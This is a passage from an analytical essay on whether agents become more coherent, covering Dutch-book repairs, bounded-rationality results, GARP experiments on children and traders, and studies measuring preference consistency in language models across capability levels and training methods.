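Suppose a forecaster gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.5. She also gives 0.3 each to rain with wind and rain without wind, and 0.3 each to rain that starts before noon and rain that starts later. Lowering "no rain" to 0.4 would make her forecasts coherent, so her guaranteed loss under the per-bet cap is 0.10. Instead she lowers rain to 0.5. Rain and no rain now add up to 1, but each pair of more specific rain forecasts still adds up to 0.6. The smallest total change that would make her coherent is now 0.20, so her guaranteed loss under the per-bet cap has doubled. Under the total cap, her guaranteed loss falls from 0.05 to about 0.033, because she can spread the remaining correction over more numbers. Lowering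 rain to 0.5 also makes her less accurate if it rains.

Learning can cause similar damage. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) questions the advice to be approximately coherent because Bayesian updating can make relatively coherent probabilities less coherent. For example, suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.2 to a low barometer reading, 0.1 to a low reading with rain, and 0.12 to a low reading without rain. The last two should add up to 0.2, so she is off by 0.02. She assigns 0.8 to a high reading, split equally between rain and no rain.

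If the reading is low, she conditionalises by dividing by 0.2, which gives credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Her guaranteed loss under the per-bet cap rises from 0.02 to 0.10. If the reading is high, she divides by 0.8, gets 0.5 for each, and is perfectly coherent. The same rule can therefore make her more or less coherent, depending on the barometer reading.

She could avoid the increase by dividing by 0.22, the sum of her two more specific probabilities, which gives about 0.45 and 0.55. A coherent agent would get the same answer from either calculation, so the usual argument for conditionalisation doesn't establish which one an incoherent agent should use.

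### Agents that cannot find the best option

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022), the economist Modibo Camara studies agents that face many connected decisions with limited computing power. He calls a way of choosing tractable if the time it takes doesn't grow too fast with the size of the problem. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, he proves that tractable choices that maximise expected utility look like a form of choice bracketing, which means making decisions separately instead of together. He also shows that a limited agent can do better by its own true objective by using rules of thumb that would not look rational to an outside observer.

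For example, a farmer might have ten fields and need a harvest from at least one of them to feed her family. Barley thrives only in one kind of summer, which has a 20% chance of occurring. Each field also suits one special crop, which thrives only in its own kind of summer, with an 8% chance. If the farmer treats the fields separately, she plants barley in all ten, and her family has a 20% chance of eating. This rule is fully coherent because it maximises the expected number of good harvests, but she needs to maximise the chance of getting at least one.

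Under another rule, the farmer goes through the fields in order and plants whatever adds most to the chance of at least one harvest. She plants barley in the first field and special crops in the other nine, which raises the chance to 92%. If she gave up this rule for the coherent one, she would lose most of her protection against hunger.

A farmer choosing between two crops for each of ten fields could compare all 1,024 plans. She may be unable to find the best plan if she has hundreds of fields and crops that thrive in several kinds of summer. Even deciding whether some plan includes a crop that thrives in each kind of summer is NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a list of "or" statements can all be true together.

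The field-by-field rule is still quick, and it always achieves at least half the best possible chance. Suppose the best plan covers some summers that hers misses. She could have planted the same crops when she reached those fields, and each time she chose something that added at least as much to her chance. So the summers that only the best plan covers can't be more probable in total than the ones hers covers.

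Yet no utility function fits this rule, because it breaks the continuity axiom. In the first field it always plants the crop more likely to succeed, however small the advantage and however much harm this does later. Suppose wet summers have a probability of 50.1%, dry ones 49.9%, and the second field can grow only a crop that needs a wet summer. The rule plants a wet-summer crop in the first field too, so the family goes hungry in every dry year. Planting a dry-summer crop there would have guaranteed a harvest. A farmer who could find the best plan every time would be coherent and do at least as well as one who followed the rule. Camara's result doesn't undermine that ideal, but it does mean that a limited agent can be worse off if it insists on coherence.

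Even when an agent can find a good repair, it may not be worth the effort. Konek notes that Staffel allows for this, since the same mental energy might do more good elsewhere. Suppose the agent with 0.4 and 0.5 deals in thousand-dollar tickets, and correcting its numbers would take ten dollars' worth of time. The correction is sure to save only $2.50 on average per pair of tickets against random prices, so it isn't clearly worthwhile unless the agent expects more than four pairs. It would save $100 at once if a bookmaker were ready to buy both tickets.

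The size of an inconsistency isn't enough to tell us whether becoming more coherent would be an improvement. Similarly, Reason and colleagues' incoherence ratio didn't predict how much a model lost from a changed choice.

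## Whether agents become more coherent over time

An agent may never become more coherent, even if it would gain from doing so. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments on people and tests of language models, and little of it follows one agent over time. Researchers more often compare seven-year-olds with eleven-year-olds, or a weak model with a strong one, and infer the change rather than observing it.

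### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

We have to use the same agenda both times, as when we compare two agents, because adding events can raise the guaranteed loss but never lower it. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4, which is perfectly coherent on that agenda. In June we also ask about rain with wind, and she says 0.65. Her guaranteed loss under the total cap has risen from 0 to 0.025, but she might have said 0.65 in January too if we had asked.

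Results from tests of choice depend just as much on the questions. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) describes two earlier experiments on college students and reports a new one. All three tested GARP, the rule against cycles in revealed preferences. When students divided money between themselves and someone else, 9% broke the rule. When they chose among bundles of eight goods, 57% did. In the new experiment, where the only goods were potato chips and fruit juice, 35% did. If the same students had taken these tests in three successive years, we might have mistaken the differences between the tests for large changes in the students' coherence.

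The wording and the order of the options also have to stay the same, or vary at random, since many agents lean towards whichever option comes first. And the researcher has to repeat each choice, because a single round can't separate a real cycle from a slip. Suppose an agent has a settled ranking of three fruits but picks the wrong one from any pair with probability e. Its three choices form a cycle if it gets only the best-against-worst pair wrong, or gets only that pair right. The probability of a cycle is therefore

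(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

When the error rate e is 0.2, the agent's choices form a cycle 16% of the time. When e falls to 0.05, they form one about 5% of the time, although the agent's ranking hasn't changed. If we had repeated each choice a hundred times and taken the majority, we would almost certainly have found no cycle at either date.

We also need to know how a random chooser would score. When e is 0.5, the formula gives 25%, the rate for someone who flips a coin. For less regular tests, a researcher can simulate the random chooser, but has to decide what "random" means. For example, someone who dislikes juice and picks at random among the bundles with little of it will usually break fewer rules than someone who picks at random from the whole list.

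Finally, an agent may do better on a second test only because it remembers the first. New questions avoid this but change the agenda. A researcher can control for that change by giving half the agents question set A first and set B later, and the other half the reverse.

### Children, students and traders

Harbaugh and colleagues asked 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates to circle their favorite bundle on each of eleven lists. Each list had three to seven bundles of chips and juice, such as two bags and four boxes. At the end, participants received their choice from one of the lists, so any choice could count. The researchers counted a choice as a violation if it broke GARP in combination with any other choice, so each participant could have at most eleven violations.

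| Group | Average violations | Afriat's index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7) | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choice | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

The random chooser in the last row picks each bundle as often as the participants did overall. On a scale from this chooser's consistency to perfect consistency, the seven-year-olds are about halfway and the other two groups are about three quarters of the way. Consistency improves a lot between seven and eleven, and almost not at all in the next ten years. Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might have shown a difference between the two older groups.

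These were different people, so the table doesn't show that any child improved. The undergraduates probably cared less about a bag of chips than the schoolchildren did. They were also a more select group, since whole classes of schoolchildren took part. If universities tend to select people who do better on this test, performance could even decline after age eleven.

The participants could also review and change their choices. The seven-year-olds made two changes each on average, and those who made more changes ended up with fewer violations, after adjusting for how many they had started with. The changes made no reliable difference among the older groups. Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that the older participants who changed their choices had no strong preferences between the bundles.

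A pilot with economics faculty and graduate students went wrong because they knew the theory and worried more about embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most of them chose bundles at the extreme ends of the lists because they knew this would keep them consistent. Someone who always takes as much juice as possible can't violate GARP, whatever she wants. Rewarding an agent for a good coherence score could likewise produce choices that are consistent but don't reflect its preferences.

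Experiments on preference reversals come closer to direct observation of people changing. In a preference reversal, someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Suppose she prefers bet B to bet A but values A at $5.50 and B at $4. A trader can sell her A for $5.50, let her swap it for B, and then buy B from her for $4, leaving her with no bet and a loss of $1.50. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, subjected people to money pumps of this kind and found that the reversals subsided.

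Experiences other than losing money can also reduce preference reversals. In an experiment with repeated auctions, reversals appeared in the first round even though participants got immediate feedback, but after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices. Participants who priced the gambles on their own, outside an auction, did not show the same pattern by the fifth round, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. In another experiment, people watched the gambles being played out many times before they chose or priced anything, and the reversals effectively disappeared. No one had taken money from these participants, who may simply have learned what the gambles were worth.

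People also correct inconsistencies when someone points them out. In an experiment that Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published in 2022, participants said which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, then saw where their choices between lotteries violated those axioms. Many revised the choices, which is good evidence that people often regard their violations as mistakes. But correcting a choice that an experimenter has just marked as inconsistent is much easier than avoiding the same inconsistency later, when the lotteries are different and no one is checking.

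A field experiment at a sports-card show tested whether gains in coherence from trading cards carry over to a separate and quite different market. People who traded cards had nearly three fewer GARP violations on average. Not everyone assigned to trade did so, and those who followed instructions may have been more careful choosers to begin with. The researchers therefore calculated bounds on the true effect, and still concluded that market experience contributed significantly to the reduction.

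The best evidence that coherence can spread to new choices comes from a trial of schooling. The trial sampled 2,812 girls in the ninth and tenth grades at 33 public schools, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. The programme gave a randomly selected group one year's tuition and a monthly cash stipend, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry. The conference paper *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?* reports that the girls who received this support were about nine percentage points more likely to pass the national tenth-grade exam. Four years after the programme, the researchers tested how well the students' choices fitted a utility function, and the supported group scored higher.

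Because the groups were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the programme without an earlier score for each girl. The programme hadn't trained anyone to pass tests of revealed preference. The difference also remained after the researchers allowed for changes in cognitive and other skills, which suggests that schooling improved the girls' choices in some way beyond making them better at reasoning in general. It is harder to say how, because the supported girls had missed less school and dropped out less often, but had also spent a year handling a cash stipend, which is practice at making choices under a budget.

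### Language models of different ability

Much of the argument about AI relies on comparing models. The 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which prompted Ajayi and colleagues' tests, measured models' preferences among outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

Critics have questioned what such answers show. Ajayi and colleagues found that many of the preferences didn't change steadily as an outcome got better, and Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences didn't affect how hard models worked. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that a model that only names the outcome it prefers never faces the consequences, so they made each model carry out whichever task it chose.

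They tested 20 models from ten companies, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model received pairs of questions in the style of the website Quora, chose one from each pair and answered it. In another, it chose between two work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and began the one it chose. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

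More capable models produced fewer cycles on the questions. The correlation between the cycle rate (on a logarithmic scale) and a general index of capability was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures, including each model's release date, and found a trend in the same direction.

Some models, however, choose mostly by position. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work assignments by odds of about 257 to 1, other things being equal. Because the researchers shuffled the order at random, the choices of a model that always takes the first option look random, and a quarter of its triples are cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out every model whose position bias was strong enough to decide about 76% of choices between equally attractive options, the correlation for questions weakened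 to −0.60 across the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation was −0.43, and the correlation for work assignments, across 13 models, was −0.25. Chance could easily produce either of these last two results in such small groups.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model whose choices cycle is incoherent whatever the reason. That is right if we want to know how a model will behave when offered options in random order. But the reason matters for predicting whether the cycles would persist. A company could remove a position bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, but a model that really preferred task A to B, B to C, and C to A would still cycle. For the work assignments, we can't tell from the evidence whether better models have better-ordered preferences or have merely stopped picking the first option.

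Even the firmer result for questions has more than one explanation. By the formula e(1 − e), a model that keeps the same ranking but follows it more reliably will produce fewer cycles, and Wang and colleagues' own results show that preferences get stronger with capability. The test was also fairly easy to pass. The researchers sorted the questions into ten categories, such as troubleshooting, ethical judgements and relationship advice, and checked only triples whose questions came from three different categories. A model that strongly preferred some categories to others could avoid nearly all cycles by following that preference alone. Triples drawn from a single category might have produced more cycles.

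Part of the trend could also come from models reasoning before they choose. The six least capable models in the study all answered without reasoning first, while the six most capable all reasoned, at least when they judged it useful. Models that reasoned also had much weaker position biases on average. Wang and colleagues mention that concurrent work by Yamin and others, which also studied revealed preferences in language models, found only moderate internal coherence.

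Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models without extended reasoning, and their results look at first like evidence against the trend. The models chose between investments with stated average returns and risks, answering with a single letter. All of them preferred an investment to one with lower returns and higher risk. Each model ranked three investments consistently at least 86% of the time, and four models always did. The models did much worse on two other tests. One checked whether a model treated two identical investments alike. The other checked whether adding a third, plainly inferior investment left the odds between the first two unchanged, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. On this second test, where a perfect score is 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.76, and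 Google's newer Gemma 4 scored 0.12.

The scores don't correct for how decisive each model is. A language model gives every answer a number, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the answers. If adding the inferior option shifts this difference by d, the model's score on the test is 2/(1 + e^d). A model that multiplied all its logits by ten would still favour the same answers, but d would be ten times as large and the score would fall sharply.

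We can correct for this approximately, because Buchanan and Foster also estimate how much a model's log odds move for each percentage point of extra return. If we treat each average score as a single typical case, the inferior option shifts Gemma 4's log odds by about 2.7. A percentage point of return moves them by nearly 1.5, so the shift is equivalent to about 1.8 points of return. The equivalent is about 3 points for the larger Llama and about 4 for the smaller one. Gemma is therefore the most coherent of the three models when the mistake is measured in return, although it is the least coherent by the published score.

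### Changes within one model

Comparisons between models can't show what made one more coherent, since models differ in their size, their data and much else. Buchanan and Foster also changed a single model and tested it again. They took Llama 3.1 8B and trained it to choose as though an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, had the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

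The number β sets how risk-averse the model should be. With β at 0.0001, an investment returning 18% with a standard deviation of 55% is worth about 17.7, and a safer one returning 5% with a standard deviation of 10% is worth about 5. With β at 0.0045, they are worth 2.9 and 4.4, so the safer one is worth more. The researchers trained one copy of the model towards each value of β, adjusting it until the odds it gave to pairs of investments came close to the odds implied by the formula. They then tested both copies on investments not used in training.

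| Test (1 is perfect) | Before | Trained with β = 0.0001 | Trained with β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with one of the letters offered | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Treats identical options alike | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Prefers higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has no sudden jumps in preference | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Ranks three options consistently | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
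| Ignores an inferior third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both copies improved on some tests, and each got worse on at least one. The held-out investments may not exactly match those in the original test, so the smaller differences could be accidental. The larger fall, from 0.920 to 0.800 in the last row, occurred because training made this copy more decisive, with about 18 times the response to differences in return. By the same rough conversion as before, an inferior third option now distorts its comparisons by about 0.6 percentage points of return, down from about 4.

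So developers can deliberately make a model more coherent, and the gain extends to investments it hasn't seen, though all of them were in the same format. Buchanan and Foster measured only immediate answers, and they leave open whether the trained preference would persist through long reasoning or carry over to other subjects.

Training for some other purpose can have the opposite effect. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied a common research technique in which developers train a finished model on invented documents, such as news articles describing an AI with an unusual concern for animals, until the model takes on the belief or habit the documents describe. Before and after this training, they asked the model to choose between pairs of items from a fixed list of 500, fitted utilities to the choices, and calculated the model's decisiveness.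 Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability that the model prefers one item to the other. If the model has a 90% fitted probability of preferring one of the items in every pair, its decisiveness is 0.8.

After the training, the decisiveness of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B fell from 0.65 to 0.33, averaged over four versions with different habits. For Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 0.85 to 0.42. The models lost much less of their general ability. Qwen's average on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and tool use fell from 80.7% to 75.1%.

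Nutter and colleagues treat decisiveness as a measure of coherent preferences, but a truly indifferent agent is perfectly coherent and scores zero, the same as a coin-flipper or an agent with circular preferences. It seems unlikely that stories about animal welfare would leave a model indifferent between hundreds of unrelated items, so the fall in decisiveness probably reflects a loss of coherence. A count of cycles from repeated choices would have been better evidence.

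The researchers avoided much of the loss by training an early version of the model, from before its developers had taught it to act as an assistant, and then adding the resulting changes to the finished model's weights. Qwen kept a decisiveness of 0.45 and Llama 0.73. They repeated the comparison on OLMo-3-32B, an open model with published checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training). Adding changes learned at any of the later stages cut the finished assistant's decisiveness from 0.61 to between 0.32 and 0.44. When the changes came from before assistant training, it was 0.63.

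These results suggest that much of a model's consistency comes from its assistant training and that later training can disturb it. A comparison of two versions of Qwen fits this explanation. When Nutter and colleagues gave the early version modest assistant training, with 200,000 examples, its decisiveness was only 0.18. The version that Alibaba released, with far more training, reached 0.65. But Alibaba's version was also much more capable, averaging about 81% on the same kinds of tests, against 38%. Ability and consistency therefore seem to rise together in ordinary assistant training, while training on invented documents halves consistency but barely changes ability.

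The OLMo developers also trained a second version from the same starting point to reason at length before answering. Its decisiveness was 0.33, about half that of the ordinary assistant. This could mean that training in reasoning does little to make preferences consistent, but the version's unusual answer format may also have affected its choices. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the format caused this version's odd results on a different test.

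Some methods directly reward a model for giving answers that fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) analyses several methods by which models improve without being told the right answers, including debate between copies of a model. It shows that all of these methods search for a set of answers in which each can be predicted from the rest.

Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. Suppose a model is asked whether it rained last night and whether the street is wet. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on the first question and, if that answer is "yes", a probability of 0.9 on the second. Then "yes, yes" has a joint probability of 0.45 and "yes, no" has 0.05, so "yes, yes" is more coherent. To find a coherent set, Qiu and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws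 a new answer given all the other current answers.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, preferring such sets is the best way of its kind to guard against learning false patterns from a few examples. Such methods have matched training on correct answers in some experiments. But "coherence" here means that the model can easily predict the answers from each other, which differs from the classical sense. A model trained on a lot of human writing may have learned that people who give rain a probability of 0.6 often give no rain 0.5. Those two answers would then count as coherent, even though they allow a Dutch book. The method will make probabilities or preferences coherent in the classical sense only if the model already predicts that consistent answers go together. Qiu and colleagues are interested in accuracy and don't test for Dutch books or cycles.

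### Whether losses push agents towards coherence

In her 2021 defence of coherence arguments, Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to greater coherence, none of which requires anyone to know about coherence theorems. An incoherent agent may notice that it is losing things it wants and change its preferences. The people or processes that produce the agent may make it more coherent so that it succeeds. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones and become more common.

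The first route has several conditions. AI Impacts explains that the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences together. The likely loss must be big enough to be worth attention. The agent must also see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change its preferences. The people whom Chu and Chu money-pumped met all of these conditions. The trades made the inconsistency visible, they lost money immediately, and they could name a different price next time. Few people meet a trader like that outside a laboratory, which may be why preference reversals are still easy to find.

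Grace argues that the pressure toward coherence can't be very strong, since people still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that this is weaker evidence about machines, because computers have quickly done things that took humans far longer. She also says that some social pressures may work against coherence, since a person who professes one set of values and acts on another may benefit from it.

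The first route is often unavailable to a language model. A model that makes inconsistent choices in two separate conversations usually can't notice the clash, because it doesn't remember the first conversation during the second. It also doesn't set its own weights. The second route depends on what the model's developers reward. Buchanan and Foster rewarded agreement with a utility function and largely got it. The researchers who trained models on invented documents rewarded something else and unintentionally made the models less consistent.

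Competition selects for overall performance, and coherence is only one part of that. A company that loses 1% of its income every year to contradictory decisions will, after ten years, have about 90% of the income of an otherwise identical rival. But if its products bring in 2% more each year, it will still overtake the rival. Competition reliably removes incoherence only when the losses it causes are large compared with the effects of other differences between competitors.

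The opposing view is that agents become capable and coherent through different activities, so they can improve in one respect without improving in the other. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can learn from its mistakes when it is trained on factual questions, because those have right answers. A choice between a safe investment and a risky one has no right answer, so such training won't necessarily correct a model that prefers safety in one conversation and risk in the next. A model can therefore reason well without having stable preferences.

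Some of the evidence on people fits this view. *GARP for Kids* reports in its abstract that participants' mathematical ability did not correlate with how consistently they chose. A later experiment with children found links between consistency and intelligence, but only after the researchers measured several kinds of intelligence separately. The Malawi trial also fits, because better reasoning didn't explain the whole effect of schooling on choices. The damage that Nutter and colleagues found is perhaps the clearest case, because the training that halved a model's decisiveness lowered its ability by only a few points.

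But many capabilities require some coherence. A program that plans a journey has to compare routes by a consistent standard, and it would plan badly if it switched halfway between saving time and saving money. Training on such tasks penalizes inconsistency even if nobody intends to enforce coherence axioms. This would explain why Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in better models, although none of those models had been trained to rank Quora questions. The effect may not extend to every kind of preference, since circular preferences about fruit wouldn't make a program worse at planning routes. The "Hot Mess" experiments, which measured coherence in a different sense, also found that models' answers became less consistent between attempts as the models reasoned for longer.

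Researchers could test the two views by training two copies of one model on equally difficult material. One copy would get tasks in which it loses points if its early and late decisions are inconsistent, and the other would get separate problems, each with its own answer. Both copies would then face the same unfamiliar choices several times. Only the first copy should produce fewer cycles than before if losses are needed, whereas both should if general ability is enough.
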